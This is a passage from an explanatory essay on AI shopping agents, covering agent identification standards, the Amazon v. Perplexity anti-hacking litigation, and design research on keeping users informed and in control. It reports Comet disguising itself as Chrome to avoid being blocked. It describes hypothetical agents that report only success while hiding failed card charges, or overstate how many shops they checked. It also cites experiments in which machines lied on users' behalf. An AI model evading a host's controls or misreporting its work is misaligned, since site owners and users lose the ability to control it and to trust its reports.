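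The signature also doesn't identify John. If 10,000 people use the same provider's agent and one of them abuses the shop, the shop sees only the agent's name and may have to block all 10,000. Rijo reports that websites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent. This identifier does not have to reveal John's name, but if every shop receives the same one, shops can compare their records and follow him from site to site. Rijo also reports that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

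### Adoption by late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF set up a working group for it in October 2025, as the history of IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* shows, with a plan to submit the main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. The group did not adopt its draft of the signature protocol until 1 September, according to the record of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group's charter covers both crawlers and AI agents that act for users, but excludes proving who the user is.

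Companies have started signing their agents' requests before the final version is out. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs only some of its agent's requests, and advises websites to keep checking internet addresses and user-agent strings. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, but that few were signed by the end of that month. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, lists OpenAI and Shopify among the other companies that sign requests.

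Most websites will probably leave the checking to the company that filters their traffic, so that company's default settings will matter a great deal. Akamai checks the agent's signature and lets each customer decide whether to admit, challenge, delay or block the agent. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), announced that its firewall would automatically allow AI agents with verified signatures. A shop that never looks at this setting accepts those agents without deciding to, much as a shop without a robots.txt file accepts every crawler.

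A shop that refused all unsigned requests would lose its human customers too, because ordinary browsers do not sign their requests. Meunier and Major argue that a host cannot infer from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. To refuse unknown agents, the shop still has to guess which of its unsigned visitors are agents, and some of its guesses will be wrong.

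### Objections to the host's veto

Server load is a weaker reason to make agents identify themselves than it seems. Nottingham observes that a site can deal with floods of requests by looking at behaviour alone, without knowing who sent them or even whether the sender is a bot. This works against a single robot that makes 1,000 requests a second, but it helps less with a thousand agents that each make only a few. None of them stands out, and the site cannot put a joint limit on agents unless it can recognise them. Even so, the site could ask agents to identify themselves as agents without asking whose they are.

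A more serious objection is that a powerful host can refuse permission in order to weaken its competitors. Suppose the largest camera shop has its own shopping assistant and refuses all others. John's agent can no longer check that shop's prices, so it becomes less useful to him however well it works. He then has a reason to switch to the shop's assistant, which may not mention cheaper rivals. The shop can say that it refuses other agents for security, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that is the real reason.

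Nottingham reports that some people value bots because they keep powerful sites in check, but that some bots have disproportionate power over sites. A small shop that refuses the leading search engine's crawler may disappear from the search results. The property argument applies equally to small and dominant shops, but their refusals have different effects. John loses little if one small shop out of 25 turns his agent away, but if the dominant shop does so, it may be deciding which agents can compete at all.

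Identification also gives hosts a way to treat agents worse than people. Some sites already try to keep commercially sensitive information, such as prices, away from bots. Suppose a shop sells a camera for $340 to someone using a browser but shows $380 to any agent that signs its requests. John's agent reports $380, and neither John nor the agent can discover the difference unless someone checks the page anonymously. This is one reason price checkers often don't identify themselves. The host's need to know who its visitors are conflicts here with the public's interest in finding out how the host treats them.

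Signing costs a small developer little, since it takes only a domain name, a pair of keys and some free software. Because the signature does not depend on an internet address, it could also help developers who cannot afford addresses of their own. Getting accepted is harder. If most large sites admit only agents on an approved list, a student with a new agent has to persuade each site, or the few companies that filter traffic for the sites, before anyone can use it, while Google's agent would be on every list from the start. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* commits the working group to examining the effects on the openness of the web and to avoiding the creation of bottlenecks.

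The loss of privacy is greatest when an agent has only one user. A key that belongs to a company with a million customers reveals little about any of them, but if John runs his own agent with his own key, every shop that checks it can recognise him. Meunier and Major concede that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that is not meant to identify itself. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the rate of requests without linking them to a particular sender. This would meet a shop's concern about load, but it would not show which company to hold responsible when an agent misuses a customer's account.

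A ban on agents can also exclude people who depend on them. Some of the critics Nottingham describes worry about accessibility tools, which use a page on behalf of someone who cannot use it unaided. If a blind customer relies on an agent to read a shop's pages and press its buttons, a shop that blocks the agent in practice prevents the customer from shopping there.

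## The view that an agent carries its user's permission

Perplexity and its supporters regard an agent as a tool like a browser. In their view, a customer may do through an agent whatever he may do himself on a shop's site, and a shop that admits him cannot separately refuse his software. When a blind customer's agent reads a shop's pages and presses its buttons, for example, it does only what a sighted customer could do with a mouse. Perplexity and its supporters apply the same reasoning to every user.

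In public, Perplexity defended this position as a matter of users' rights. Digital Commerce 360 reports its claims that people have "a right to select high-performing AI agents" and that corporations should not push them towards other technology to earn more from advertising. In court, the company compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout without anyone concluding that Apple has visited the shop.

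Two groups of outside organisations filed briefs supporting Perplexity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). It had an interest in the case because a rule that treats a browser's developer as the visitor to every site could apply to Firefox too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University were more concerned about reporters and researchers. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises their warning that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. For example, a reporter who suspects a shop of overcharging some customers may need software to collect hundreds of prices, and the shop has good reason to forbid it.

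The tool view also avoids a practical difficulty. Password managers, translation add-ons and screen readers all act on pages a shop has sent to its customer. If each needed the shop's consent, John would have to read the terms of 25 shops before he could safely translate a page.

But a browser opens the page John chose, while an agent chooses some of the pages and buttons itself. A shop can reasonably reply that it agreed to deal with John, not with a company whose model makes decisions for him. American courts had already dealt with parts of this disagreement, mostly under one statute.

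### Three cases before Comet

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. According to Cooley, a company that sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

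In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. With its users' consent, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent their friends messages promoting its own service. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet address, but it continued from other addresses. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that once Facebook had objected, Power Ventures needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The judges gave the example of someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, where the bank can refuse to let him in despite the friend's consent.

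*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. His department had given him access to the database but forbade such searches. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability under the statute depends on whether a person may enter a system or part of it, not on why he does so. The Court compared this to whether a gate is up or down. It warned that if breaking a rule about purpose were a crime, the statute would cover a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

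A year later, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit concluded that copying profiles LinkedIn had made visible to everyone was probably not access "without authorization", since no one needs permission to view a public page. But Ropes & Gray note that a lower court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

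These decisions left John fairly safe, because Amazon had given him an account and so had allowed him to access its site. It was less clear whether Perplexity needed its own permission, though *Power Ventures* suggested that it did once Amazon had objected.

### Amazon sues

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray, and it later tried to block the Assistant by technical means. HaystackID reports that Amazon approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. On 31 October, in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents. Comet had been sending Chrome's user-agent string, and Perplexity had a reason to keep it, because a string that identified the Assistant would have let Amazon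 block it.

Amazon's letter was milder than the one Facebook had sent Power Ventures. According to IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Facebook had revoked access outright, whereas Amazon would let Perplexity continue if its agents identified themselves and followed the store's conditions. Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation", and Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

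On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Chesney found that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She followed *Power Ventures* in treating the customers' permission as insufficient. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, including copies held by its service providers.

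The order did not affect Comet's users. Chesney delayed it by a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

When three appeals judges heard the case in June, one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. That would make the case much like that of the safe deposit box. Stockopedia also quotes Tung's remark that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy".

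### How the appeals court reasoned

On 4 August 2026, the three judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion. It differs from Chesney's order mainly because the appeals judges first asked who had made the visits, while Chesney had concentrated on whether Amazon authorised them.

The judges used a definition based on *Van Buren*, in which a person accesses a computer by entering the system or part of it. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which might cover anyone who obtains information from a website. Reading a screenshot of an Amazon page would not meet the judges' definition unless the reader had also entered Amazon's computers.

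The judges then noted that Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, but only the browser on John's computer connects to Amazon. They concluded that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers" (quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

Amazon answered that the Assistant acts on its own like an efficient human shopper, and that Perplexity's servers direct it. A person can enter a building by sending a remote-controlled machine through the door, so perhaps Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant.

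The judges rejected this too. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and they read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It is the user who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

Under this reading of "whoever", the Assistant cannot be the culprit, but Perplexity still could be, because the definition the judges cited, from another part of the federal criminal code, expressly includes companies. The judges still had to decide whether the Assistant was the user's tool or Perplexity's. They chose the user, who gives it each task and whose browser sends every request, over Perplexity, which supplies its instructions.

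To reach this result, the judges had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. They noted that the earlier court had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook, and had mostly analysed authorisation. The facts also differed, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges found a closer comparison in *Meta v. BrandTotal*. In that 2022 case, a district court found that it was not access when a browser extension copied data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's Assistant does much more than copy, but neither product's maker contacted the website directly as Power Ventures had.

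The judges were also cautious because the CFAA carries criminal penalties. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused, and the same wording applies when a company sues. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who sent it there might have been guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the break-in. The judges thought that would be a strange outcome for a law aimed at hackers.

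Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access". This is perhaps the least convincing part of the opinion, because Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions on which button to press, and so seem to help cause the request that follows.

To obtain an injunction before trial, Amazon also had to show that it faced harm money could not later repair. It argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. If the Assistant bought John an overpriced camera, he would be harmed before Amazon was, though he might blame Amazon. The judges also found Amazon's security evidence unpersuasive, because its expert could not fully reproduce the risks the company alleged. They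 weighed Amazon's claims against Perplexity's investment in Comet and the interests of its users, and concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent ...".

### What the judges left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking statutes on the evidence so far. A full trial could produce different evidence about how Comet works. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that, because the judges ruled on access, they did not consider whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

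They also declined to say what would happen if a provider had more control over its agent, or if the agent were more autonomous. A provider that chooses every click looks more like the visitor than one that only supplies the software. If an agent works for a week from a single sentence of instructions, its user controls very little of what it does, and it becomes harder to defend calling the agent his tool. The opinion gives no way to measure the provider's control or the agent's autonomy.

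They also did not rule out claims under contract or tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Websites may also rely on trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with property.

Another gap did not come up in the case. Suppose a flaw in the shop's site lets John's agent open another customer's orders while looking for his receipt. The CFAA covers only intentional access, and John did not intend this. If Perplexity is not the visitor, it has not accessed anything either. A screenshot on Perplexity's servers would now show the other customer's address, but a criminal court might find nobody to convict.

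### Back in the lower court

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, filed a supporting brief arguing that the three judges had disregarded evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had created "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an agent is responsible for what it does, as MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports. The point about control is fair, because the judges had accepted that Perplexity's servers supply the instructions but said little about how much control would be too much. But on 10 September the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals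 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Such an error could matter a great deal because the judges had limited their ruling to Comet as the record described it.

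Over the same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords, which it keeps in secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

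Constantin describes both moves as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. LinkedIn's eventual victory over hiQ shows that this can work, but it is easier against a customer than against a provider. John accepted Amazon's conditions when he opened his account. To win against Perplexity this way, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also agreed to those conditions, or that it had wrongfully led customers to break them.

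### The same errand on two machines

Suppose John gives the same instruction to two agents. Comet runs in the browser on his laptop, and the other agent runs in a browser on its provider's servers. OpenAI built its ChatGPT agent this way in 2025, with its own virtual computer. Both agents log in to John's account, look at the same pages and buy the same camera. After the ruling, Comet's provider has a good defence to a CFAA claim, but the other provider has to argue a point the judges did not decide.

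The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. This may reduce a developer's legal risk, but it doesn't help Amazon, which receives the same requests either way. If anything, Amazon finds them harder to recognise when they come from John's home connection than when they come from a data centre. A rule that depended only on the route requests take would therefore favour the design that is harder for a host to detect.

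It would also give the wrong answer if a criminal took over John's laptop with malicious software and used it to enter Amazon. The criminal would not contact Amazon's servers directly either, but any court would surely say that the criminal had accessed them. The two cases differ because John asked for the camera but not the break-in, so the route alone cannot determine who the visitor is.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that when an agent carries out its user's task, courts should presume that its provider shares the user's authorisation, wherever the software runs. The website could defeat the presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for a purpose of its own. The presumption would apply if Perplexity's agent bought John's camera for him, but the website could defeat it if Perplexity used his login to collect prices to use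 in a product it sells to other shops.

Wu takes this from the law of agency, under which people who act for others have authority only for the task they were given. It has some support in computer law. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who had a right to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit held that using a forbidden method to take permitted data did not violate the California statute. Wu's test would probably not change the outcome of *Power Ventures*, because the messages sent through Facebook promoted Power Ventures itself.

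However, the test requires a website to prove something it cannot easily observe. Amazon sees the requests but not John's instruction. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit. That is true, but lawsuits are slow and expensive. Many visits will also serve two purposes. A provider might buy the camera as John asked, then keep the screenshots to improve its next model. Wu would allow only what is needed for the user's immediate command, which would exclude keeping the screenshots for that purpose.

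A shop could still object that customers cannot always pass on their permission. A gym that admits John has not agreed to admit whoever John sends in his place. Wu would reply that an agent is closer to John's running shoes than to a friend with his membership card. That reply depends on accepting the tool argument, and in Amazon's view an agent that picks its own route through the shop is more like the friend.

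Liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not depend on who enters the system. A person commits an offence by causing "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to data on any computer, or to enable someone to secure it, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Perplexity sends instructions that cause John's laptop to act, and it sends them to obtain pages from Amazon. Sending everything through the laptop would therefore probably protect the company much less in Britain.

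The dispute would instead be about consent, which the Act requires from someone entitled to control the kind of access in question. Amazon would argue that it controls access to its own servers and had refused Perplexity. Perplexity would argue that the access was John's and that Amazon had consented to it. A British court would therefore face the same question that Chesney answered and the appeals judges avoided. But the Act creates crimes and gives companies no general right to sue, so Amazon could not simply have brought the same lawsuit in London.

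### What the user risks

If John is the one who accesses Amazon, he may also be legally responsible for that access. HaystackID cites Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, who expects frustrated websites to send demands to users, much as the recording industry once sued its customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's account appeared, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users too.

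Under *Van Buren*, such a claim looks weak in an ordinary case. Amazon has given John an account and a password, and a ban on agents restricts how he uses them, not whether he may enter. Wu extends this argument to Amazon's technical blocks, because they targeted the software and left John's login valid. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether limits of that kind count as gates, so the point is uncertain. John's position would be much worse if Amazon closed his account and he had the agent open another under a false name.

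The ruling also removed one criminal risk for John, who could have been charged with helping Perplexity commit a crime if the judges had accepted Amazon's theory. The ruling treats John as the person who enters, and he has permission to be there.

John faces a more immediate risk under his contract with Amazon. Its terms let it close the accounts of customers who use agents in ways that break its rules, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest it had done this to anyone using the Assistant. If Amazon closed his account, John could lose his subscriptions and order history, which may matter more to him than a small claim for damages. Amazon would lose customers if it closed thousands of accounts, which probably explains why it has preferred to pursue providers.

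Goldman finds neither side attractive. If courts enforce every website's terms against its visitors, people will have to check for permission before they do ordinary things online. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and it is not obvious why the law should ignore them. Wu notes that Amazon itself runs a feature called "Buy for Me" that completes purchases for its customers on other retailers' sites. If a website's host alone decided whether agents could use it, any of those retailers could make the same arguments against Amazon.

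John may also struggle to prove what he asked for. If Amazon accuses him of having an agent reload 25 product pages every minute, the best evidence is his instruction and the record of what the agent then did. HaystackID points out that much of this record can be stored on the provider's servers and deleted on the provider's schedule. A letter asking Perplexity to keep it would not bind the company if it were not a party to the case. John would generally need a subpoena or a court order, and the record might be deleted before he got one.

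## The view that people must be able to understand and interrupt the agent

Some people who design agents think users should always be able to read their agent's record and stop the agent while it works. John, for example, would then not need a subpoena to see his agent's record. On this view, an agent that follows every rule is still unacceptable if its user cannot understand what it is doing.

Alan Kay, who helped to develop the graphical interface with overlapping windows, explained in 1989 why agents differ from other software. According to Parry, in *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, Kay thought people had extended their powers in two ways, by handling tools and by managing others who work towards their goals. Using an agent is a form of management, in which people often learn the result later from whoever did the work, rather than seeing it directly as they do when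 they hit a nail. In *User Interface*, Kay imagines agents as guide, coach and amanuensis (an assistant who takes dictation). He cared less about an agent's power than about whether people could trust it, which he thought would depend on how well it could explain itself.

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman says that people need to feel in control of their jobs, relationships and machines to be comfortable with them. He worried about how they would feel when a program answered their mail. Drivers took decades to accept the automatic choke and the automatic transmission, which are far simpler than agents. He thought the best remedy was a good "conceptual model", an account of how the agent works that lets its user make sense of each action. Early agents would have to convey this model continually through graphics, sound and short messages, which users could turn down as they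 came to trust the agent.

Norman also wanted agents to hide complexity, which is much of their value, while still letting people see how they work. On John's errand, the agent might display a single line, "18 of 25 shops checked, best price $340", and let him open it to see which seven shops are unchecked and why.

People can feel in control of an agent when they are not. A large stop button may reassure John even if it only closes a window while the provider's servers continue the errand. Bradshaw and colleagues hoped that policies could also govern how agents deal with people, and wanted to base such policies on observation of how people work together.

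### Strong enough to take over, too weak for trouble

John can step in only if he notices that something is wrong, and a capable agent may hide the signs. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

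Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames accidents like this on automation of intermediate intelligence. It can take over a person's job, but it cannot handle every abnormal situation and does not keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. Bainbridge (1983) had already described the irony that a machine usually does the routine work while a human operator stays responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator has to take over when the work is hardest, often with little recent practice.

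Norman imagines a captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer. If an engine gradually loses power, the autopilot silently corrects the course. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause.

A fuel leak in 1987 ended better because the second officer spoke up. He noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling although he was feeding all the engines from tank 2. He did not know why, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the plane began to roll. It was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and fuel was streaming from the wing.

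The wheel had been turning in front of three people the whole time, and Norman concluded that displaying information is not enough if nothing draws attention to it. He wanted continual, ordinary feedback of the kind an experienced crew gives in conversation, not more alarms. When every instrument sounds a warning at its own fixed threshold, the crew gets many warnings and cannot rely on them.

He also had evidence that automation was not the real cause. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no reply, which did not alarm him because this captain hardly ever replied. United Airlines had tested similar situations in a simulator by having captains feign incapacity during an approach. A quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground, and the other crew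 members needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. These were trained pilots sitting beside the controls, so the mere presence of someone who can interrupt offers less protection than it seems to.

Norman did not oppose automation, and pointed out that accident rates had fallen as airlines introduced it. Writing later about self-driving cars, he restated the danger, saying it is greatest when automation is nearly complete, because the people supervising it come to expect it to do its job.

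A shopping agent could go wrong in the same way as the 747. Suppose a shop rejects John's card. His agent tries a second shop, which also rejects it, and then a third, less careful shop, which accepts it. The agent reports only that the purchase succeeded. If it had mentioned the two refusals, John would have known that his bank may have spotted a thief using his card.

### When to ask and when to act alone

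An agent that mentioned everything would save John little work. Under what researchers call adjustable autonomy, a person or a rule can change how much an agent does alone as it works. The simplest rule compares the value of acting with the value of asking.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program built at Microsoft in the late 1990s. LookOut read a user's incoming e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

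Horvitz gives the general formulas without working through figures, but John's errand can supply some. His agent has found the camera for $340, and it estimates a probability $p$ that John wants it to buy now. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth this much to him, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| The agent's choice | John wants the camera now | John does not want it now |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without asking | 1 | 0 |
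| Notify John and ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Asking is never the best outcome, because it interrupts him, but it is never very bad. The expected value of each choice is its value in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
EU(\text{buy}) &= p \\
EU(\text{ask}) &= 0.9p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 + 0.1p \\
EU(\text{nothing}) &= 0.4p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.6p
\end{aligned}
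$$

Asking becomes better than doing nothing when $p$ exceeds $2/7$, or about 0.29 (the notify threshold). Buying becomes better than asking when $p$ exceeds $8/9$, or about 0.89 (the act-alone threshold). If the agent is 60 per cent sure, buying is worth 0.60, doing nothing 0.64 and asking 0.86, so it should ask.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If John is in a meeting and an interruption is 0.2 worse for him than before, the agent should ask only when $p$ is between about 0.57 and 0.67. If the shop accepts free returns, an unwanted purchase might be worth 0.7 instead of 0, and the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.89 to 0.5. This is another reason to let people undo an agent's actions, as Norman wanted, because an agent can reasonably do more without asking when its mistakes are easy to reverse.

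LookOut's users could enter their own values or simply set the two thresholds. Horvitz also tried to limit the disruption from wrong guesses. If nobody answered LookOut's question, it apologised and disappeared. When it could not work out which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose.

The rule works well only if the agent's probability is accurate. Suppose the agent puts $p$ at 0.95 in cases where John wants the camera only 70 per cent of the time. It will buy without asking, for an average value of 0.70, when asking would have been worth 0.87. Because its overconfidence stops it from asking, John will find out about the purchase only after it is made.

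Expected values also protect poorly against rare disasters, because a small error in the probability can matter a great deal when the loss is large. Bradshaw's group mentions work by David Pynadath and Milind Tambe that combines expected-value reasoning with hard safety constraints. An agent designed that way could decide for itself whether to ask about a $340 camera, but could not spend $4,000 however sure it was. Pynadath and Tambe's method assumes that all the agents are of the same kind and motivated to cooperate, so it would not cover strangers' agents at a shop.

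The table represents only John's interests. If his agent would have to reload a small shop's pages a thousand times to be surer of the price, the rule counts what this is worth to John and leaves out the effect on the shop.

### Shneiderman and Maes on whether to delegate

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated whether people should hand tasks over to agents at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debate.

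Shneiderman preferred direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people see the objects they are working on, point at them, and can quickly reverse each step. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity, with sliders for removing films that were too long or of the wrong type. A similar display for Maryland's juvenile justice department showed 4,700 young offenders and how many days each had waited for a decision. Some dots formed lines, which represented groups of young people whom police had brought in on the same day for possessing drugs. His team had initially mistaken the lines for a bug. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns, which a person can see in a tenth of a second.

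But his main concern was responsibility. He argued that people who understand the display and feel in control will take responsibility for their decisions. He worried that they would not take responsibility for the choices of a "magical agent".

Maes replied that some jobs are not worth doing oneself, however good the interface. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even with a perfect interface for doing it. Her group had built agents called Kasbah that traded second-hand goods. A student could tell one to sell a CD for $12, to accept no less than $9, and to hold out until nearly the end of two months. She also thought displays like FilmFinder needed well-organised information, and the web was not well organised.

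Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he might have written her last slide himself. He accepted that software could adapt in complicated ways beneath the surface, as a car engine does, provided users could still predict the effect of their actions, as a driver can when pressing the pedal.

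Maes seems right about the search for John's camera, since no single display covers 25 shops with separate websites. Once the agent has collected the quotes, though, Shneiderman's approach suits the decision better. John can look at a table of prices, delivery dates and returns addresses and see at once that the cheapest shop is the only one without a returns address, which an agent might not have mentioned.

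Shneiderman used his own camera as an example of the remaining difficulty. Maes had called its autofocus a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took photographs with it during one of the debates, and nearly all were unusable because the camera focused on a small area at the centre, usually the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman put part of the blame on Wexelblat, part on himself for not explaining how the focus worked, and part on the manufacturer for not giving an adequate sign of what the camera had focused on.

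Misplaced expectations are harder to avoid when an agent seems human. Norman observed that people who see a program recognise spoken words tend to assume it understands the language, and that a face strengthens this expectation. He saw no moral problem in a human-like agent as long as nobody was deceived, but thought users should be able to choose one without a face. Shneiderman objected more strongly, arguing that human-like designs deceive users, mislead designers into leaving out important functions, and weaken people's sense of responsibility. He cited the failure of Microsoft's BOB, which had tried to make the computer sociable. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had been nearly invisible.

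*Making Agents Less Annoying* describes the evidence on how animated agents affect users as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. The language-model agents of the 2020s raise the same expectations without a face, because they write fluent sentences in the first person. If John's agent writes "I checked all 25 shops", he will probably believe it. A count from the program's log, showing that it opened pages at 18 of them, would be more accurate.

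### What surveys and experiments found

*Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, a chapter in the same 1997 book as Norman's essay, criticized researchers for paying relatively little attention to how people might experience agents while working hard to make them smarter and more lifelike. There is now more evidence on this, though much of it concerns AI in general.

The Pew Research Center surveyed a representative sample of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. About three-quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, but about six in ten wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives. Their answers also depended on the task. Roughly three-quarters thought AI should play some part in forecasting the weather, and a similar share thought it should play none in advising people about their faith. The survey supports Norman's point about control, but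 Pew did not ask whether people would let an agent spend their money, so it does not show where they would set the limits.

Usage records fit another of his predictions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in over two-fifths. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures do not prove that experience caused the change, because people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product. The figures also come mostly from programmers, who can judge an agent's work better than most shoppers can.

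The best experimental evidence concerns Shneiderman's worry about responsibility. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in four main studies. The first two studies tested honesty by having participants roll a die ten times in private and paying them one US cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

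In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported its own rolls, and the other three instructed a machine to report for them:

- People who wrote rules had to state which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- People who trained the machine chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six.
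- People who set a goal turned a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who set a goal. A second study, of 801 people, let participants in the three machine groups decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

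According to the researchers, a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, whereas someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly deny having asked for a lie.

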